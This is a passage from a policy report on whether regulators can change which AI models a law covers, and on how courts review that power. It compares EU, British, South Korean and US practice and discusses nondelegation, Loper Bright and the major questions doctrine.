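TikTok and Meta won, but the court kept the annulled decisions in effect so that the Commission would not have to refund money it needed for supervision. The Commission has up to 12 months after the judgments become final to fix the problem. But it appealed the Meta judgment on November 20, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*, and both judgments were under appeal by the end of March 2026. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists nine more lawsuits over later fees. Every platform still paid on time in 2025, for a total of €54.8 million.

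### Britain's ministers and the Online Safety Act

The British Parliament can let a minister amend a statute by regulation. Lawyers call this a Henry VIII power, after a king who governed partly by proclamation. Both Houses must usually approve important regulations, while others take effect unless either House rejects them. Neither House can normally amend a regulation, and the House of Commons last rejected one in 1979, so Parliament has less control in practice than it does formally.

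Courts provide another check. In 2016 Britain's Supreme Court struck down a regulation that would have denied legal aid to most people who had not lived lawfully in the country for a year. The statute let the minister change which legal services qualified for aid, but the court held that this power did not extend to excluding a group of people. Similarly, a power to change which models an AI law covers might not let a minister exempt a class of companies.

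The Online Safety Act 2023 splits the decision about scope among several bodies. Ofcom, the communications regulator, researches possible thresholds and advises the minister. The minister sets them by regulation, Parliament votes, and Ofcom then works out which services exceed them. "Category 1" services have the heaviest duties. Under the 2025 regulations, a service is in Category 1 if it recommends content to users and has more than 34 million monthly users in Britain, or more than 7 million if users can also forward or share content.

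Parliament had wanted the minister to be able to cover small services too. During the bill's passage, the House of Lords changed an "and" to an "or" so that a service could qualify for Category 1 because of its features alone. The minister followed Ofcom's advice and required a large audience anyway, leaving the power to cover small, risky services unused. Critics in the Lords objected in February 2025, but they could only accept or reject the regulations as a whole.

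The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, challenged the regulations in the High Court in 2025. It argued that thresholds designed for social media would also cover an encyclopedia written by volunteers. Category 1 services must let adults verify their identity and filter out unverified users. Wikimedia feared that these requirements would disrupt editing and endanger anonymous contributors.

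The court dismissed the claim in August 2025. It found that the minister had considered what the Act required and that the choice of thresholds was not irrational, even if they might catch services that posed little of the intended risk. Ofcom had also not yet decided whether Wikipedia belonged in Category 1. But the judge warned that the ruling did not give the government a "green light" to impose rules that would seriously impede Wikipedia. If the rules did so, the minister might have to amend the regulations or create an exemption to respect freedom of expression. The power to change scope helped the regulations survive because the government could still correct a threshold that covered too much.

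### South Korea's threshold by decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. If an AI system's training compute exceeds a threshold, the Act requires its developers to identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and to monitor safety incidents. The Act leaves the threshold to a presidential decree, which set it at 10^26 operations and added conditions about how advanced and risky the system is. A system that exceeds the compute threshold can still fall outside the rules if it doesn't meet those conditions.

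A decree can also add new areas to the Act's list of "high-impact" uses, which includes healthcare and hiring, if they significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. This gives the Korean government more control over scope than the European Commission, which can add uses only within areas that lawmakers have already listed. But Korea's penalties are much lighter, with fines of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000.

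South Korea's science ministry drafts a change to the decree and normally publishes it for at least 40 days of comment. The cabinet then considers it and the president signs it. The constitution requires the National Assembly to define specifically what it delegates, and courts can refuse to apply a decree that goes further. The Assembly can object that a decree conflicts with the Act, but it has no veto and has to amend the Act to reverse a lawful threshold.

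### How these systems compare with the United States

| Way of changing scope | Time | Legislature's control | Courts' role |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | Up to six months after adoption, plus preparation | Parliament or Council can block it | Can annul it |
| EU designation of one model | Takes effect when the developer is informed | None over the single decision | Can annul it |
| EU guidelines | 87 days in 2025 | None | Can reject the Commission's reading |
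| British regulations | 16 months from the Online Safety Act to its first Category 1 thresholds | Both Houses must approve, but cannot amend | Can quash them |
| South Korean decree | About a year from the Act to the first decree | Assembly can object but not block | Can refuse to apply it |
| US federal rule | Six months to more than four years | Congress must pass a measure to overturn it | Can vacate it |

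The British and Korean times are for setting a first threshold, and changing one number later should take less time. The delegated act on platform fees is a better guide to how long the EU's objection period lasts in practice. The Commission adopted it on March 2, 2023, and the EU's official journal published it just over three months later, on June 9.

Much of the delay in the US comes before a rule is final, when the agency gathers evidence and answers comments that companies may later use against it in court. The Commission also consults, but EU judges usually give it considerable discretion on complex technical questions, though they were much stricter about procedure in the TikTok case. A developer would therefore have a weak case in the EU courts if it argued only that 10^25 is the wrong number, but a strong one if it could show that the Commission had bypassed Parliament and the Council.

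The remedies also differ. An American court that finds a rule unlawful usually vacates it, which can free companies from it at once. In the EU, TikTok won its case in September 2025 but could still be waiting for a lawful fee decision well into 2027.

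## Can Congress constitutionally delegate the power to set scope?

A company challenging a scope decision in an American court can argue that the agency went beyond its statute, or that Congress had no right to give the agency such a power. Article I of the Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not hand that power to anyone else. An agency that lost on nondelegation grounds could not fix the problem by writing a better rule, because it would no longer have the power to write one.

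Congress can almost certainly give an AI regulator power over its own scope if the statute provides some guidance. The Supreme Court has found a delegation excessive in only two cases, both in 1935, and in 2025 it upheld a definition that an agency revises as technology changes. But several justices have favored a stricter test, under which the exact wording of the power would matter much more.

### The intelligible principle test

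The modern test comes from a 1928 tariff case, *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States*. Congress had set a tariff of four cents a pound on the chemical barium dioxide and let the president adjust the rate by up to 50% to offset differences in production costs between the United States and competing countries. The Court unanimously upheld this power because Congress had laid down an "intelligible principle" for the president to follow. To apply the test, judges generally ask whether Congress has made clear the policy an agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority, as the Supreme Court explained in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

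Both 1935 cases involved the National Industrial Recovery Act, a New Deal law. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, the Court struck down a power to ban the transport of certain petroleum products because Congress had given the president no criterion for deciding whether or when to use it. *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* concerned a power to approve "codes of fair competition" for industries across the country. Congress had given little guidance beyond the general aim of reviving the economy.

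The Court has since accepted much looser instructions than a tariff formula. It has let agencies regulate broadcasting in the "public interest", recover "excessive profits" from military contractors, and set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". In each case the justices used the rest of the statute to interpret the phrase.

The air quality case, *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), added that the more power Congress delegates, the more guidance it must give. Congress must give substantial guidance to an agency whose decisions affect the entire national economy, but it need not give any on how to define "country elevators", a type of grain elevator that was exempt from certain air pollution rules. The Court's example of a minor delegation was therefore a power to set scope, since the definition determined which grain elevators had to comply.

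How much power an AI regulator has when it sets its own scope depends on the duties that covered developers face. Deciding which developers must publish a safety report is a fairly small power. If covered developers need a license, Congress should give more guidance, because the agency could determine who may sell the most advanced AI in the country.

### Temporary bans on new drugs

Congress has let an official quickly extend a criminal law to new products, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld that power in *Touby v. United States* (1991). The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five lists, called schedules. To add a drug, the attorney general normally had to ask the Department of Health and Human Services for a scientific evaluation, consider eight factors, give notice, and hold a hearing. The health department could veto the addition, and anyone harmed by the addition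 could challenge it in a court of appeals.

This typically took 6 to 12 months. Drug makers exploited the delay by slightly changing the chemistry of a banned drug, so that the new version had similar effects but was not on any schedule. In 1984 Congress responded by letting the attorney general schedule a drug temporarily after 30 days' notice. The health department could not veto a temporary order, and the statute barred courts from reviewing it. The order lasted a year, or 18 months if the attorney general had started the permanent process.

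The attorney general passed this power to the Drug Enforcement Administration, which used it in 1987 against a drug known as Euphoria. While the temporary order was in force, agents searched the home of Daniel and Lyrissa Touby and found a working drug laboratory. The Toubys appealed their convictions, arguing that Congress had unconstitutionally given the attorney general legislative power.

They conceded that the statute's standard, "imminent hazard to the public safety", was an intelligible principle. But they argued that Congress must give more specific guidance when an official's rules can send people to prison. The Court did not decide whether that is true, because it found enough limits in the statute to satisfy even a stricter rule:

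- The attorney general had to find that scheduling the drug was necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety.
- He had to consider the drug's history and current pattern of abuse, how widespread, lasting and serious the abuse was, and any risk to public health.
- Within those factors, he had to consider actual abuse, diversion from lawful uses, and secret import, manufacture or distribution.
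- He had to publish a notice 30 days in advance, notify the health department, and take its comments into account.
- To put a drug on the most restrictive schedule, he had to find that it had a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use, and no accepted safety even under medical supervision.

The Toubys also objected that the attorney general could both define a crime and prosecute it. The Court answered that the Constitution separates the three branches of government but leaves Congress free to choose which executive official does a job.

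The bar on judicial review was harder to defend, since an intelligible principle is supposed to let courts check that an agency has obeyed Congress. The Court decided that the bar only delayed direct challenges, by up to 18 months, and that defendants could still contest a temporary order at their trials. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote separately that the Constitution required giving defendants that opportunity.

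An AI developer could similarly keep a dangerous model just below a compute threshold, and *Touby* suggests that Congress could let a regulator cover that model within weeks. The statute would need to require a finding of danger and specify what evidence the regulator must consider. *Touby* also supports the provisional orders in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Those orders would lapse within 45 days, and courts mostly could not review them until a final order followed. But anyone prosecuted for breaking a provisional order would have a strong constitutional claim if the law prevented them from contesting the order at trial.

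### Justice Gorsuch's stricter test

In 2019 the Court came close to changing the doctrine in a case about whom a law covered. A 2006 federal law required sex offenders to register in the states where they lived, worked or studied. Congress let the attorney general "specify the applicability" of these requirements to the more than 500,000 offenders convicted before the law passed. Herman Gundy, one of those offenders, moved to New York after leaving prison and did not register. A court convicted him, and he argued that Congress had let the attorney general decide whether the law applied to people like him.

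In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled against Gundy by five votes to three, but without a majority opinion. Four justices read the statute as requiring the attorney general to register all earlier offenders as soon as feasible, which left him discretion mainly over timing. They wrote that if this delegation was unconstitutional, "then most of Government is unconstitutional". Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but said he would support reconsidering the Court's approach to delegation if a majority were willing.

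Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas. Gorsuch read the law as letting the attorney general register all, some or none of the earlier offenders, and change his mind at any time. Successive attorneys general had taken different positions.

According to SCOTUSblog, Gorsuch would let Congress delegate in only three situations. Congress could make the policy decision itself and leave the executive to "fill up the details". It could write a rule whose application depends on facts that the executive finds. It could also give the executive broad discretion over matters that fall partly within the president's constitutional powers, such as foreign affairs.

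Justice Brett Kavanaugh had not taken part in *Gundy*. When the Supreme Court turned down a similar case later that year, he wrote that Gorsuch's analysis "may warrant further consideration in future cases". That suggested a possible majority of five for a stricter test.

### A definition that changes with technology

In June 2025, the Court voted 6–3 in *Consumers' Research* to keep the intelligible principle test. Roberts and Kavanaugh both joined Justice Elena Kagan's opinion.

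The case was about a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecommunications companies must pay into it, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) works out how much. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, argued that these payments were taxes and that Congress therefore had to set a rate or a maximum amount.

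Kagan found a limit in the statute's requirement that the payments be "sufficient" for the program, which rules out collecting too much as well as too little. She wrote that a friend who was asked to order enough food for five people and ordered 500 boxes of pizza would not have followed instructions. A numerical cap would not necessarily restrain the agency more, because Congress could set it at $5 trillion.

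Likewise, a statute that let a regulator choose any compute threshold between 10^20 and 10^30 operations would give it hardly any guidance, despite the numerical limits. Congress could control the regulator more closely by specifying which dangers justify covering a model, even if the statute contained no numbers.

The Supreme Court also upheld a definition much like the one an AI regulator would need. Congress had described universal service as "an evolving level of telecommunications services" that the FCC must establish periodically in light of new technology. The challengers said this let the FCC redefine the program however it liked. Kagan replied that a fixed definition, such as a landline in every home, would have become obsolete long ago. The FCC could change which services it funded, but each service had to be affordable, essential to education, health or safety, and already used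 by most residential customers.

This is good support for letting a regulator update the definition of a frontier model, though the comparison isn't exact. The evolving definition determined which services received money, whereas an AI definition determines which companies must obey the law. The FCC also had a power of that kind, since it could require additional telecommunications providers to pay "if the public interest so requires", and over time it had added companies that sold prepaid calling cards and internet calls. But the majority focused on the services and the amount of money, so its decision supports this power only indirectly.

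Gorsuch dissented again, joined by Thomas and Alito. He argued that, except for direct taxes on property, the Court had never let an agency impose a domestic tax at a rate Congress had not set. The rate had risen from less than 4% of the companies' relevant revenue in 1998 to nearly 37%, with no change in the statute.

He also accused the majority of rewriting the law. The statute told the FCC to "consider" its criteria for choosing services, and the FCC had long maintained that it did not have to meet every one, but the majority read them as separate requirements. That could matter for AI laws, which often list factors a regulator must consider. If the list is part of a definition, a court might require the regulator to satisfy every factor.

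The decision settled that Congress does not have to set a numerical limit, even when it lets an agency raise money, and that a definition can change with technology within fixed criteria, but it left open how much an agency can decide without such criteria. The majority declined to rule on two provisions that let the FCC fund "advanced" and "additional" services. *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine*, an article from the Cato Institute, argues that none of the Court's precedents would prevent it from striking down a statute in future. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, predicts that lower courts will develop the idea that a larger power needs tighter limits.

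Kavanaugh thought the Court's other recent restrictions on agencies had reduced the need for a stricter test. But he suggested that a stricter version of the nondelegation doctrine might apply to independent agencies, whose heads the president cannot remove at will. The main federal AI bills of late 2026 would largely avoid this problem by putting the regulator in the Commerce Department.

### Three clauses for an AI law

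Suppose Congress is choosing among three clauses. The first lets an official raise a compute threshold, but not lower it, after considering listed criteria. The second lets an agency redefine "frontier model" to protect against major security risks. The third lets an agency apply the law to any AI system it chooses. The current test would probably allow the first two but not the third, and Gorsuch's test would also put the second in doubt.

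| Clause | Intelligible principle test | Gorsuch's test in *Gundy* |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a number, using listed criteria | Survives | Probably survives |
| Redefine "frontier model" to protect against major security risks | Probably survives | Uncertain |
| Cover any AI system, with no guidance | Probably fails | Fails |

A power to raise the threshold, similar to the one in the July FRONTIER Act, is narrower than the 1928 tariff power because it works in only one direction, but it has no counterpart to the tariff power's 50% limit. An official could in theory raise the threshold until the law covered nobody, so the listed criteria have to provide the limit. Under Gorsuch's test, Congress has made the main policy decision by choosing to regulate models above a certain size, and the official fills in a detail. A lawsuit is also less likely because a developer the law no longer covers has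 little to complain about.

The power to redefine "frontier model" is much wider, but "major security risks" gives about as much guidance as "requisite to protect the public health". The phrase requires the agency to cover models because they are dangerous, so a court could strike down a definition the agency chose for some other reason. The delegation would be safer if Congress also named the kinds of harm and the evidence to consider, especially if the law imposed heavy duties.

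A court using Gorsuch's test might decide that choosing who must obey the law was the main policy decision, as Gorsuch did in *Gundy*. The government would answer that the president already has constitutional powers over national security. That argument is stronger for rules on exports or foreign developers than for a rule on how a California company trains its models.

Congress could also rewrite the clause so that the agency finds facts. For example, the law could cover any model that tests show would give a non-expert substantial help in making a biological weapon. The agency would still have to decide how much help is substantial, but Congress would have chosen which danger the law addresses.

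The unguided power looks like the one in *Panama Refining*, but a court would first search the rest of the statute for a limit. For example, one section of federal pesticide law seems to let the agency declare any organism a "pest", but another restricts that power to organisms that are injurious to health or the environment. If an AI law had a stated purpose of preventing catastrophes, a court could similarly read the agency's power as limited to systems that might cause one. The court would strike down the clause only if it could find no such limit.

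Congress avoids the delegation question if it writes the threshold itself. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that several legal challenges that can defeat an agency's definition cannot be brought against a statutory one.

### Delegation to private bodies

Private companies and nonprofits have much of the expertise in testing AI models, so Congress might want one of them to choose the threshold or the tests. The Supreme Court has been more suspicious of delegation to private groups. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), it struck down a law that let some coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of the industry. The Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form", because companies' interests often conflict with those of the competitors they would regulate.

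Congress then changed the law so that boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices and a government agency approved, rejected or modified them. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). In 2025 it applied the same rule to the private company that helps the FCC calculate payments into its fund. The company's projections have no effect until the FCC approves them, and the Court found it irrelevant that the FCC rarely changed them. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson doubted whether the Constitution contains a separate rule against private delegation.

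A private laboratory could therefore recommend a compute threshold or a list of dangerous capabilities, as long as a government official had the final decision. Van Arsdale and Frazier point out that an agency that adopts a private technical standard in a regulation must specify the version, and the regulation does not change when the private body updates the standard. Congress, however, can adopt future versions directly. For example, federal law defines "drug" partly by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a privately published book of drug standards.

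In 2026 several prominent people, including Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, supported an AI regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a nonprofit corporation that oversees American securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AI developers would have to join and pay for a similar body, which would examine their models before release and monitor them afterwards. A government agency could veto the body's decisions.

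In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which has made the same argument in court. He bases the objection on the Appointments Clause, which sets out how federal officers are appointed, rather than on nondelegation. FINRA's leaders examine firms, write rules and enforce federal law, but neither the president nor a department head appoints them. On this view, SEC supervision does not fix the problem, because people with real executive power must be properly appointed officers.

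Defenders of the FINRA model can reply that a private body under close government control only assists the agency, as in *Sunshine Anthracite*. This is a good answer to a nondelegation challenge, but it does not fully answer Morgan. In his 2025 dissent, Gorsuch asked whether the leaders of the FCC's private company were federal officers, but noted that neither the parties nor the appeals court had addressed the question.

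The timing of government review also matters. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington found that FINRA had probably broken the rule against private delegation by trying to expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. A private AI regulator that decided which developers had to join would be setting the law's scope, so Congress should require the supervising agency to approve each such decision before it takes effect. Congress could reduce the appointments problem by having the agency's head appoint the regulator's leaders or by limiting the regulator to making recommendations.

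### State constitutions

The federal nondelegation doctrine does not bind state legislatures, and state courts apply their own constitutions. New York's leading case is *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), in which the state's highest court struck down an agency's restrictions on indoor smoking. The court accepted the broad power over public health that the legislature had given the agency, but objected to how the agency had used it. The agency had weighed health against business interests in choosing exemptions, acted after the legislature had repeatedly failed to agree on the issue, and needed little technical expertise to write the rules.

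Expertise would help an AI regulator in New York defend its decisions in court, but the regulator could still lose if it overrode a choice legislators had made. For example, using a general power to bring distilled models under the RAISE Act would be risky for an agency because the legislature has already removed them.

California's courts are more lenient. They ask whether the legislature has settled the fundamental policy and given adequate direction for carrying it out, and give weight to safeguards against abuse. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the state supreme court allowed a city to tie its firefighters' pay to wages in Los Angeles, even though other governments would determine the amount. SB 1047's power to adjust a compute threshold would probably have passed this test easily, since the legislature had already decided to regulate large and expensive models.

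## How do courts treat a scope power that the statute leaves unclear?

Even if the Constitution lets Congress give an agency power over its own scope, a company can argue that the statute doesn't do so. This argument succeeds far more often than a nondelegation challenge, because statutes are often vague and the company only has to show that the agency misread the law.

Since 2024, federal courts have decided for themselves what an unclear statute means, including how far an agency's authority extends. An agency still has discretion if Congress expressly told it to define a term. But it cannot replace a number in the statute with its own, and it may need especially clear permission for decisions of vast economic or political significance.

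### Deference under Chevron

For 40 years, courts often let agencies decide what an unclear scope power meant. In *Chevron U.S.A., Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), environmentalists challenged an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule that let states treat all the polluting equipment in a plant as one "stationary source." They argued that the Clean Air Act did not allow this.

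The Supreme Court upheld the rule using a two-step test. A court first asked whether Congress had directly answered the question. If it had, that answer was final. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if the judges would have chosen another. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) lists three assumptions behind this deference: that ambiguity implies a delegation, that agencies know more than courts about the statutes they administer, and that agencies answer to voters through the president.

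Chevron suited a regulator that needed to change its scope, because an agency could change its reading of an unclear statute and courts would accept the new reading if it was reasonable. If a law covered "frontier models" without defining them, an agency could have set the threshold at 10^26 operations and lowered it to 10^25 two years later.

In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), the Supreme Court considered whether courts should also defer to an agency about the limits of its own power. Federal law requires state and local governments to act on applications to build wireless facilities within a reasonable time, according to Willamette Law Online's *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013). The FCC decided how long was reasonable, and local governments objected that it had no authority to do so.

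The Court ruled 6–3 that the usual deference applied. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, called the distinction between an agency's interpretations of its own jurisdiction and its other interpretations "a mirage", according to SCOTUSblog. In either case, judges had to ask whether the agency had gone beyond what Congress allowed. Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, warning of the "growing power of the administrative state". He thought a court should decide for itself whether Congress had given an agency authority over a question before deferring to the agency's answer.

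### What Loper Bright changed

Eleven years later, Roberts wrote the majority opinion in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Fishing companies had challenged a rule that made them pay for the government observers on their boats. Six justices concluded that judges must use their own judgment in interpreting statutes, because the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". On this view, even an ambiguous statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress passes it. Roberts added that deference is perhaps least appropriate when the ambiguity concerns the scope of an agency's own power, which leaves little of the *City of Arlington* ruling in force.

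An agency can still persuade a court that its reading of the statute is best. That reading carries more weight if it draws on the agency's expertise, dates from around the time the statute passed, and has stayed consistent. An AI regulator will struggle to meet the last two conditions if it has to revise its reading as the technology changes.

Courts must respect an agency's choice if the statute gives it discretion. One of the Supreme Court's examples is a federal wage law that exempts some paid companions for people who cannot care for themselves, "as such terms are defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary". This is a scope power, because the Secretary's definitions determine which workers the law protects. Other statutes tell an agency to fill in the details of a program, or use flexible words such as "appropriate". Under all of these statutes, a court still checks that the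 agency has stayed within its authority and explained its decision properly.

Many statutes will be less clear than the wage law. Sohoni, in *Chevron's Legacy* (2025), argues that Congress does not need a set phrase to delegate the power to interpret a term, but that ambiguity alone is no longer enough. How much freedom agencies keep will depend on how readily courts find a delegation when a statute is neither explicit nor merely ambiguous.

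Courts still defer to agencies on facts and policy. Suppose a regulator finds that a company trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the company says it used only 9 × 10^25. A court would probably accept the regulator's figure if the evidence supported it. But if the regulator and the company disagreed about whether "training" includes the computing used to generate training data, the court would decide what the law means itself, unless Congress had told the agency to define the term.

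Justice Elena Kagan used AI as an example in her dissent, warning that courts would now "play a commanding role" in deciding what rules constrain its development. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests that she probably overstated the effect on AI, because Congress can still expressly direct an agency to define a term. A statute worded like Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting, would probably be safe. Her warning applies better to laws that only imply the power to define a term.

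Loper Bright rests on a federal statute, so state courts can follow their own rules when they apply state law. Those rules matter for AI because California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws and Congress has not. Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, found that Hawaii's Supreme Court strongly criticized the decision, while courts in states that do not defer to agencies tended to approve of it.

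### The small electric motor under both rules

The dispute over small electric motors shows how much the change can matter. The Department of Energy had set the upper limit at 3 horsepower, but the National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA) wanted 1.

A federal court decided the case under Chevron in 2011. It found that the statute's definition did not settle whether a motor of 1 to 3 horsepower could be "small", and it upheld the department's answer because it was reasonable. The court did not have to decide whether NEMA's answer was better.

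Today, a court would first ask whether Congress had given the department the power to define the term. The statute told the department to set testing requirements and efficiency standards for small electric motors, but did not expressly tell it to define those motors. The department could argue that it could not set the requirements and standards without a definition. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* considers this argument less likely to succeed than the one that won in 2011. If the argument failed, the judges would compare the two definitions and choose the one more faithful to the statute. The department could not later adopt a different definition just because motors or energy prices had changed.

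The 2011 decision probably still stands, since Loper Bright did not call into question earlier cases that relied on Chevron. But a federal AI regulator would have no such cases to rely on when defending its definitions.

A similar dispute could arise if Congress copied the May 2024 version of California's SB 1047, which used the performance of a 2024 model as a standard. If the law did not expressly let an agency convert that standard into a compute figure each year, a developer could challenge any figure the agency announced. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary so much that a judge might have to choose between very different figures.

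### When an agency replaces a number in the statute

The closest precedent for changing an AI threshold is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014). The Clean Air Act requires a permit to build or modify any plant that could emit 250 tons a year of "any air pollutant", or 100 tons for certain types of plant. Any plant that could emit 100 tons a year also needs an operating permit.

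In 2007 the Court held that the Act's general definition of an air pollutant included greenhouse gases. The EPA then set greenhouse gas standards for cars and concluded that these automatically triggered the permit requirements for plants. But businesses emit far more greenhouse gas than conventional pollutants, so thresholds designed for large industrial plants would also have covered hotels, shops and office buildings. The EPA estimated the effects:

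| | Before | With greenhouse gases at the statutory thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit applications a year | About 800 | Nearly 82,000 |
| Yearly cost of running the construction program | $12 million | More than $1.5 billion |
| Sources that need operating permits | Fewer than 15,000 | About 6.1 million |
| Yearly cost of running the operating program | $62 million | $21 billion |

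The EPA responded by setting higher thresholds for greenhouse gases and phasing them in. From January 2011, plants that needed a construction permit anyway because of other pollutants had to control their greenhouse gases if they emitted at least 75,000 tons a year. From July 2011, a plant needed a permit for its greenhouse gases alone if it could emit 100,000 tons a year. The EPA said it would then consider lowering the thresholds, though not below 50,000 tons, and promised further rulemaking by April 2016.

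The EPA lost by five votes to four on these new thresholds. Scalia's majority opinion held that greenhouse gases alone could not trigger the permit requirements, since the EPA admitted that this would make the programs "unrecognizable" to the Congress that designed them. Nor could the EPA fix the problem by changing the thresholds, because it had no power to rewrite clear statutory terms, and a numerical threshold is about as clear as a statutory term can be. Justice Stephen Breyer disagreed, and would have let the EPA read an exception into the number when it no longer made sense as a cutoff.

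The EPA could have chosen not to enforce the law against small businesses, but that would not have protected them, because private citizens could also sue under the Act and violations could cost up to $37,500 a day. The Court wrote that an agency short of resources "may change its own conduct, but it cannot change the law". It decided this while Chevron was still in force, so an agency that rewrites a statutory number today should expect to do no better.

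The EPA still got most of what it wanted. Seven justices let it require greenhouse gas controls at plants that needed a construction permit anyway. According to the government, these plants produced about 83% of the greenhouse gases from American stationary sources, compared with 3% from the other plants the EPA had tried to cover. For plants that already needed a permit, the Act did not specify how much of a pollutant they had to emit before controls applied, and the Court noted that the EPA had long set minimum amounts for other pollutants. An agency therefore has more freedom to set a threshold if Congress has not already written one into the statute.

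Suppose a federal law required a permit for every model trained with more than 10^26 operations and gave nobody the power to change that figure. The agency could not raise the threshold to 10^28, even if applications overwhelmed it and the change would only relieve companies of duties. It also could not lower it to 10^25 to cover a dangerous model. But if the law also required permits for "substantial" modifications without specifying an amount, the agency would have a better case for setting one.

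### Powers too important to imply

The greenhouse gas decision also helped develop the major questions doctrine. The Court said it expected Congress to "speak clearly" before giving an agency decisions of vast economic and political significance. It was suspicious of agencies that found such a power in an old statute, as the EPA had when it claimed authority over millions of small businesses.

The Supreme Court first used the name "major questions doctrine" in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act let the EPA base limits on power plants on the "best system of emission reduction", and the EPA read this as letting it push the country from coal toward cleaner energy. The Court accepted that the words could literally mean that, but required clear authorization from Congress for such an important decision. Justice Kagan dissented, arguing that Congress had used broad wording so that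 new science would not make the Act obsolete.

The doctrine might also restrict a seemingly broad scope power over AI. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a hypothetical law that requires licenses for frontier models and lets the Commerce Department update the technical conditions that define them. The department uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test after developers find a way to build very capable models with little compute. A court could decide that Congress had not clearly authorized a new and broader licensing system based on less objective criteria.

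As with nondelegation, such a challenge would probably be stronger if covered developers needed a license than if they only had to publish safety reports. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that, under the major questions doctrine, Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could make developers get approval for their models.

### The 2026 tariff decision

The Supreme Court divided over the doctrine in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). A 1977 emergency law lets the president "regulate" imports to deal with a foreign threat. President Trump used it to impose tariffs of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners, and at one point raised the total rate on most Chinese goods to 145%. The Court ruled 6–3 that the law did not authorize any tariffs.

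Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. Roberts, joined by Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, emphasized that no president had used the law for tariffs in almost half a century. Kagan and Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough to reach the same result, because the law listed many specific powers but never mentioned tariffs or duties.

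The justices also disagreed about whether the doctrine applies to foreign affairs, which matters for AI rules based on national security. The government argued that it should not, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed in a dissent joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He had made a similar argument in the 2025 case about the FCC's telephone and internet fund. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett refused to apply a foreign affairs exception to tariffs because they considered tariffs a power of Congress alone, but they did not decide whether the exception might apply to other powers.

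A company could use the decision to challenge an action like the Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic. It could point out that the department had never used export controls that way. The government could reply that export controls, unlike tariffs, are an ordinary tool of national security and exist to restrict access to technology. The result would probably depend on the wording of the export control law, since no majority of the Court has settled how the doctrine applies to such powers.

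Roberts's opinion also observes that when Congress means to delegate power over tariffs, it refers to duties explicitly and often limits their size and duration. One statute allows a temporary surcharge of up to 15% for 150 days, while others require an investigation and public hearings first. Congress could write an AI scope power the same way. For example, it could let an official, after a public hearing, lower a compute threshold by up to a factor of ten for two years.

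### How often agencies lose

The Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under Chevron since 2016, so Chevron's end mostly affects lower courts, which were still using it in 2024. The Congressional Research Service expects that agencies may win less often in those courts, but notes that judges could offset this by giving more weight to agencies' views or by reading more statutes as delegating authority to agencies. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Sohoni cites, suggested that a 3% or 4% rise in the rate at which courts reject agency actions would be surprisingly small and a 30% or 40% rise would be shockingly large.

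Craig collected early evidence from decisions that cited Loper Bright between late June and late December 2024. The sample included all 111 such decisions by federal appeals courts and 121 trial court decisions that discussed the case seriously. Courts fully upheld a new agency rule in 6 of 37 direct challenges. In the other 31 (84%), they blocked the rule, struck it down or sent it back to the agency.

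Agencies did much better defending orders, such as permits and penalties. Courts upheld 54 of 76 orders (71%). Agencies won 63% of civil cases overall.

Loper Bright may not have caused these losses. The study did not compare the 37 decisions with similar ones from before 2024, and Craig thinks that many of the rules would have been vulnerable anyway. Sometimes several courts ruled on the same rule, and some of the losses were temporary blocks. But the decisions do suggest that courts scrutinize an agency's power more closely when it issues a new rule than when it issues an order. They treated the validity of a new rule as a question of the agency's authority 18 times, compared with 5 times for orders.

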